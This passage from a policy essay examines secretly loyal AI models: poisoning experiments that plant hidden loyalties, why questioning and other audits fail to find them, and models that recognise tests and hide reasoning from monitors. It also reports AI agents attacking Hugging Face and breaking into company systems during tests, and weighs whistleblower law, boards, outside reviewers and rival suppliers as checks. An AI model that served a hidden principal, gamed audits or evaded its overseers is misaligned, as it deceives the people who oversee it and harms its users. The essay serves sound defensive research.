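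| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appeared when it should | Revealing answers at level 4 | Revealing answers at level 5 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 1 of 150 | 6 of 150 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 1 of 150 | 3 of 150 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 3 | 1 |

The loyalty was about as strong at all three shares of poisoned data, but questioning the model revealed almost nothing, even with the principal's name. Petri did little better, bringing out the loyalty in 3 of 20 fifth-level conversations with the 6.25% version and never with the other two. The data reader found at least one poisoned conversation every time, which is enough to start an investigation.

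The counts are tiny, however. Samples of 100 random conversations would include, on average, about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the reader gave its worst rating to somewhere between a third and a half of them. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in each sample. If both rates held in a dataset of a million conversations with 100 poisoned ones, reviewers would have to sort through about 20,000 false alarms to find perhaps 40 poisoned conversations. The method looks much less practical when such a small share of the data is poisoned.

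These poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise, because they encouraged extreme and harmful acts. Data for a subtler loyalty might look innocent. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, a model learned to like the United Kingdom from examples that no longer overtly referred to it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that liking a country is very different from having a strategy for serving it, and leaves open whether the same technique could produce such a strategy.

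This experiment tested one narrow loyalty, to one well-known politician, in models far smaller than frontier models. Auditors would have more chances to notice a broader loyalty, but a more capable model might hide its loyalty better. The results are good evidence that a model can hide a loyalty from people who only question it, but weak evidence of how often a full audit of a frontier model would fail.

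### What access to the model's internals adds

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it predicted its reward system would score highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model in a contest. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only the model's answers, did not.

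Each winning team had both the data and the weights, so the contest can't show how much each contributed to their success. The teams also weren't looking for a loyalty, because the objective served no principal. But the fourth team's failure fits the pattern in the Qwen experiment. Lamerton and Roger add that direct questioning never worked in Marks and colleagues' tests under realistic conditions, while sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret, could recover the objective.

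A simpler tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a particular kind of activity inside a model. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to detect models with planted backdoors. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody knows whether this would work on a model whose maker had trained it to deceive such tools. They did not try any white-box methods on their own models and suggest that others do so.

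Internal evidence could be especially useful against a broad loyalty, because a model that looks for chances to help its principal must consider many that it does not act on. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* proposes searching for signs of this, such as a substantial probability on a favourable action that the model did not take. A loyalty that needs a password might leave no such traces until someone enters it. Auditors must also distinguish loyalty from ordinary knowledge. Any model that can answer questions about the Chinese government represents it internally in some way, so auditors must check whether that representation affects decisions where it should be irrelevant.

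Results on ordinary backdoors suggest caution about how much audits can find. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some could flag a poisoned model but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. A flag would justify delaying a release but would not show whom the model served. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* studied a problem similar to that of auditors who know what a secretly loyal model would do but not under what circumstances. The researchers started with the harmful action and used the model's internals to search for what triggered it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

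Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box testing inadequate and want developers to combine white-box tests with audits of the training data. They accept that thoroughly examining a model with trillions of parameters is expensive, and that attackers will adapt to each new method. They would also test every version saved during training, not only the last. If a suspicious difference first appeared between two versions, investigators could focus on the training data used between them, provided the company had kept secure records.

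### Models that suspect a test

Frontier models often recognise when they are being audited, a problem that hardly arises with small models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. It found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

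A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test influences a model's choices. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored the extent of this influence. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the internal evidence linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

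Test awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the American level, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

A model with a secret loyalty could defeat the comparison method if it suspected a test, because it would have reason to treat every name equally and auditors would find no difference. If a model can tell when it may be being tested, a clean result is therefore weak evidence that it has no secret loyalty, though an unexplained preference would still be good evidence that it does. Developers could instead look for unequal treatment in records of real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, but this would require reading their customers' conversations.

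Auditors can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this too is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing down any working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when asked to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers did not measure how often models do this unprompted.

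Developers have published little about whether their audits would catch a loyalty that someone had planted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, but this argument takes up less than a page, compared with nearly 40 for the seven other claims in its case about misalignment. The report also lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

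### How short the list of principals is

Banerjee is more hopeful about audits because the list of plausible principals is short. It covers senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, the United States and its allies, as well as the leaders of AI companies. About 25 high-priority names is reasonable for one company's model, since three officials from each of six governments and six of the company's executives would make 24. Including more allies could easily double the list, but 50 names would still be manageable.

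Knowing the name of a suspected beneficiary would help auditors only a little. It would bring them to the fourth level in the Qwen experiment, where between 3% and 6% of answers revealed the loyalty. They would still have to guess which situations activate it, and these can't be readily listed the way governments can. Testing 25 names in 40 possible situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. Testing 2,000 names would take 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger think even a moderately broad search of this kind would cost too much. A frontier developer could probably afford the 20,000-conversation audit, but 20 conversations were too few to distinguish some of Lamerton and Roger's loyal models from models not trained to be loyal.

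Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 1% of innocent names, a list of 25 will most likely produce none, but a list of 2,000 will produce about 20. Many of those 20 would be employees, and the company would need to repeat the tests with new tasks before treating any of them as a suspect.

The list is most useful against principals who are prominent and acting for themselves. Auditors can easily name a company's chief executive and compare how the model treats that person with how it treats rival executives, much as Finke and Casper compared companies. The auditors would have to allow for the mild favouritism that several models already show towards their makers. Rival governments are just as easy to name, but a state could have a model favour a friendly politician abroad or a company it secretly controls, and neither would be on the list. With Chinese models,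 auditors would also have to separate any hidden loyalty from the political alignment that the law openly requires.

Employees appear on the longer list only if the company knows who has had access. Even then, the list leaves out staff at firms that supply training data and any intruder using someone else's account. An employee might also act for a relative, a business partner or a cause. A model is likely to have little information about an ordinary engineer, so a loyalty to one might depend on a password rather than a name. Auditors could then test the right engineer's name thousands of times and see nothing unusual. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* concedes that listing principals works less well for such loyalties.

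Banerjee's claim therefore holds best for executives and for states that act in their own name. For lone employees and for states that use proxies, records of who changed the data are a better place to start.

### Who runs the audit

A chief executive is the easiest principal to name but may be the hardest to test for, because an employee would have to propose checking whether the model secretly served their own boss. The chief executive could also remove their own name from the list of principals to test for, limit the auditors' time or withhold the training data, leaving them only the methods that failed in both experiments. The company's board could guard against this by setting the list in advance and including the company's own leaders.

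Outside auditors are harder to pressure, though they depend on the company for access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, used API access and some information from Anthropic to assess the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Nothing suggests that the arrangement distorted the findings, but an audit for secret loyalties on the same terms would be largely black-box. Anthropic has since given METR much more internal information for a separate assessment, so companies can allow deeper access when they choose to.

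Government auditors have a conflict of interest when the suspected principal is their own government. AISI, for instance, is part of a British ministry, so it would be a poor choice to test whether a model secretly served British ministers. It is much better placed to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an American executive.

A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to control the auditors, but it may have stolen their tests or recruited someone who writes them. It could then check in advance whether the model it tampered with passes, so a pass would mean very little. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping some tests off the developer's network and writing others only after training has finished, so that the service cannot prepare for them. They would have to write new tests after each update.

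A lone employee usually has no say over the audit and may not know what it contains. An employee on the audit team is the exception, but a company can limit that danger by having a second team choose some of the tests.

Banerjee and Aarne propose a way to test how well these auditors would perform. Under a government programme, specialist security firms would try to subvert models on copies of a developer's training systems. The firms would start with full access and knowledge of all the defences, then have progressively less of both in later rounds. If the auditors did not know which models had been altered, the results would show how often they detected a planted loyalty and how often they wrongly flagged a clean model. Banerjee and Aarne are not sure that copies would be realistic enough, but they think an attack on a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars of computing.

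## Whistleblowers, boards, outside reviewers and rival suppliers

A chief executive can overrule the company's own auditors and the security staff who read its logs, but would find it harder to overrule a state attorney general, a director someone else appointed, or a customer who also buys from a rival. These people can act without the executive's permission, but they must first find out that something is wrong, and most of what they know about a model comes from the company that made it.

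### What California protects

Employees see orders, datasets and test results long before outsiders do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside testing organisations.

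The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which probably means safety and security staff. A data engineer who found a strange set of training examples might not qualify, and a contractor almost certainly wouldn't. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

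SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This exception helps when the complaint is about the chief executive, but it doesn't forbid anyone from passing the complaint on to them. An anonymous reporter would also be easy to identify if only three people knew about the order.

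An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee even without the report. Meanwhile, a court can issue a temporary order against the company, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

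### Whether a secret loyalty would count

SB 53 does not mention secret loyalties, so an employee reporting one would have to present it as something the law covers. One possibility is a "catastrophic risk", meaning that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

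A model that would attack a power grid for a foreign state might meet this definition, but one that quietly favoured a candidate in an election would not. If a spy or a lone employee had implanted the loyalty, the model could well be evading its developer's control. If the chief executive had ordered it, the company could argue that the model was doing what its developer wanted, and an employee who reported it could answer that the model was evading its users' control. The whistleblower needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but would have to speak up without knowing which interpretation a court would accept.

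An employee could instead report that the company broke the transparency rules in SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders and outsiders. They must not make materially false statements about it. An employee who saw someone bypass the required approval for a change to the weights could report the breach without having to prove whom the model served. However, the framework has to address only catastrophic risks, the security requirement covers weights but not training data, and a change that the chief executive approved might not count as unauthorised. The fine is at most $1 million per violation.

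The law offers little protection against a loyalty that the US government has ordered. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

An attorney general who receives a credible report can investigate and sue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. In July, agents running on those models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The suit relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which give California powers beyond SB 53. The complaint cites OpenAI's statement that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but the victims of a secret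 loyalty might never notice anything to report.

### Federal and European rules

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Laws for private companies generally protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. Implanting a loyalty may not be illegal, so an employee might have no violation to report. The False Claims Act may help in some cases, because it protects people who expose companies that cheat the federal government. That could include a company that sold the army a secretly loyal model as a neutral one.

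Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. A model loyal to a foreign government would fit this description much more easily than it would fit California's. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for such a law, think the amendment has the best chance of reaching a vote. Elsewhere in Congress, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

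The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure. An employee who reasonably believed that someone had tampered with such a model could report a breach of those duties directly to a public authority, and could sometimes go to the press if the authority failed to act or the danger was imminent. But the directive leaves national security to the member states, and it is of little use to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

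| Rules | Whom they protect | What people can report | Would a secret loyalty count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety and security staff at frontier developers | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Only if it threatened mass casualties or enormous damage, or involved a broken safety promise |
| Grassley's bill (not law) | Employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | A substantial and specific danger to health, safety or national security | Probably, if the danger was serious and the evidence specific |
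| EU directive | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Possibly, as a failure to reduce risks or secure the model |

Protecting whistleblowers restrains executives most, because they usually need helpers, who could report them. It does less against an employee who confides in nobody. A foreign recruit's colleagues may notice something odd, but they would normally report it to managers who also want to catch a spy, so they have less need of protection.

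### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR.

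Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. In it, the researchers deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

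Both sides agree that Wang opened the email and that Korbak and Balesni talked to outside organisations. They disagree about whether this broke the rules, and outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the rules or OpenAI's evidence. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and relies largely on the researchers' version, but is right that OpenAI has not published evidence for its version.

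None of the three claims to have discovered a secret loyalty. The case matters here because someone who did suspect one might need an outside expert to confirm it, and SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient. Korbak and colleagues say that former coworkers are now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals have weakened this check, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

OpenAI also has good reason to be strict about confidential information, since a foreign intelligence service would value an employee who could read an executive's email. But an executive with something to hide could use vague confidentiality rules to get rid of anyone who asked questions. The researchers want OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would make it easier to tell a leak from a legitimate report, and harder to invent a violation afterwards.

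### Boards

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, which no employee or outside tester can do. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, the Trust can elect directors and, over time, choose a majority of the board. An executive who wanted to control the board would therefore have to win over directors the Trust had picked.

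The Trust and the board receive Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic says independent outsiders can review the reports. The Trust reportedly has the power to require such a review, which would be a valuable check because a chief executive could not simply decide against it. But the Transparency Hub's summary of the Trust's role mentions neither this power nor any use of it.

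Company staff write the risk reports, so an executive who had implanted a loyalty could try to keep any sign of it out of them. Anthropic's promise to give the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees helps a little, because an engineer who works with an approval process every day can tell whether staff really follow it as the report describes, while a trustee cannot. The engineer could then report a violation of Anthropic's safety policy through the company's anonymous channel. A complaint against a chief executive would have to reach someone outside the executive's control, such as a trustee, to be useful.

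Even a board that knows enough may be unable to act. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The dispute did not involve a secret loyalty, and clear evidence of one might have turned the staff against Altman. But directors who accused a popular executive based on ambiguous test results could expect a similar revolt.

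Boards do little to restrain rogue employees or foreign states. They meet too rarely to catch an employee altering a dataset, and they are no better than the company's security staff at spotting a spy. If a government compelled the company to cooperate, a secrecy order might prevent anyone from telling the directors.

### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers have more technical skill than most directors, but they see only what the company shows them. In September 2026, Altman said that giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees was "a great idea". Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies committed to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", so a company that ignored them would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

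California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, before each release, to disclose how far they were involved. It doesn't require the developer to show those third parties its training data, or to delay a release if they object. One of the bills Saxena describes would require outside audits of advanced models.

An outside reviewer who finds something suspicious can tell the board, alert the authorities or publish the finding, depending on the contract. Outside review is most useful against executives, who can order their own staff to drop an inquiry but not METR's. An executive can end the arrangement, but doing so mid-review would attract attention. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissals to justify limiting METR's access, which would have much the same effect but be less conspicuous.

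Reviewers with access to training records could also expose a lone employee's tampering, especially if colleagues had been too trusting. But a foreign state could exploit this access by recruiting someone at a small non-profit reviewer, which probably has weaker security than the developer. Reviewers should therefore be able to read data and weights but not change them.

### AI models that refuse to help

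An executive who has replaced engineers with AI agents no longer has to persuade engineers, but the agents may have been trained to refuse improper orders. Forethought recommends that AI systems doing AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security.

Anthropic has adopted a broader rule. Since January 2026, it has asked Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. The rule appears in *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which describes the values Anthropic tries to give its Claude models and which the company uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* also explains that accepting human oversight "does not mean blind obedience, including towards Anthropic".

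The constitution, however, asks Claude not to undermine people with proper authority to stop or correct it, even if it is confident that they are wrong. Askell and Carlsmith argue that training is far from perfect, so a model may have harmful values that people need to correct. Under this approach, an agent ordered to implant a loyalty should decline, but should not sabotage the company's systems or resist retraining. The executive could then shut it down and try a different agent.

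A company's leaders control how it trains its models, so they could train the next version not to refuse, or use a helpful-only model. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that some specialised models do not fully fit it. They also expect to revise it and warn that Claude may not always behave as it describes.

Companies already relax their safeguards for internal work. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in a briefing that companies often had not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally. OpenAI has confirmed that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said that its models were running without their usual monitoring and filters when they broke into three companies' systems during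 tests. These cases show that an executive who asked for an unrestricted model would not be making an unusual request, though they don't show that the models would have helped to implant a loyalty, because a trained refusal is different from a filter.

Somebody still has to do the retraining or provide the helpful-only model. If every available agent refused, the executive would have to ask human engineers, any of whom might object or tell others. Refusal is therefore a much stronger check when a company strictly limits access to helpful-only models and records their use. The company should also report serious refusals to someone outside management, because a refusal that only the executive can read alerts nobody else.

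An AI agent's refusal to help may be enough to end a lone employee's plot, because the employee can't change how the company trains its agents. A foreign state's recruit faces the same obstacle inside the company, but the state can prepare the data elsewhere with its own models. A government that compels a developer to cooperate can order it to supply an agent that won't refuse.

### Models from rival companies

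A customer can get some protection without the developer's help by buying models from several companies and comparing their work. A defence ministry might ask three models to assess the same weapons contract. If two found a serious flaw and the third kept leaving it out, the ministry could investigate the third or stop using it. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

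Comparing models from rival suppliers is more likely to reveal a secret loyalty than an accidental fault. Companies use similar training methods, so an accidental fault may appear in all their models. A secret loyalty exists only where someone implanted it, and few people could do that at more than one company. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, has no authority over OpenAI's training runs. If the leaders of both companies had implanted loyalties to themselves, the models' answers would still differ because each model would favour a different person.

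Suppose that a particular principal has a 5% chance, a figure invented for illustration, of subverting each of three companies' models, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all three models serve this principal is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A customer who uses all three suppliers is therefore more likely to have a disloyal model than a customer who uses one, but much less likely to have no uncompromised model to compare it with. Using several suppliers helps only if somebody investigates when the models disagree.

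Even models without secret loyalties often disagree, because they are trained differently and make different mistakes. If a ministry ran 10,000 tasks a day and the models differed significantly on 5% of them, its staff would have 500 disagreements to examine. They would do better to look for a pattern, such as one model repeatedly favouring the same company, than to treat each disagreement as evidence of tampering. But a loyalty that activated once a year might never produce a pattern. Using more suppliers also puts confidentiality at risk, since each may see the customer's sensitive material.

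#### When the models share a weakness

A foreign state could recruit people at several companies, in which case the failures would not be independent. A 2% chance that one state had subverted all three models in the example would raise the chance of a shared loyalty to at least 160 times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth supplier would not help if the state had recruited someone there too.

A state may not need to infiltrate each company separately. Developers train on much of the same public text, so the same poisoned pages could reach several of them, although the effect on each model would be hard to predict. Developers may also hire the same firms to write or rate training examples. Products from different companies can also contain the same underlying model, as when Anysphere built its coding model on one from Moonshot AI. Customers therefore need to know where each model came from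 as well as who sells it.

A government can also compel every developer within its jurisdiction. A customer worried about pressure from the American or Chinese government could add a model from the other country, but would then be giving sensitive work to a company that the other government could pressure.

#### When one company is far ahead

Comparing rival models also becomes less useful if one company's models are much better than everyone else's. Weaker models might fail to recognise subtle manipulation, and when the strongest model disagreed with the others, a customer might assume it was right. Such a gap could open once AI speeds up AI research, since a small lead might then grow quickly. The leading company's executives would also have the most to gain from a secret loyalty at that point.

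Weaker models could still check work that is easier to verify than to produce. For example, they might confirm that code lets the wrong person read a file, even if they couldn't have written it. They would be much less help with a long-term military strategy, where nobody can quickly test whether the advice is sound. Forethought also recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent organisations. Those organisations would then have a tool as powerful as the one they were checking, but if it came from the same company, it might have the same loyalty.
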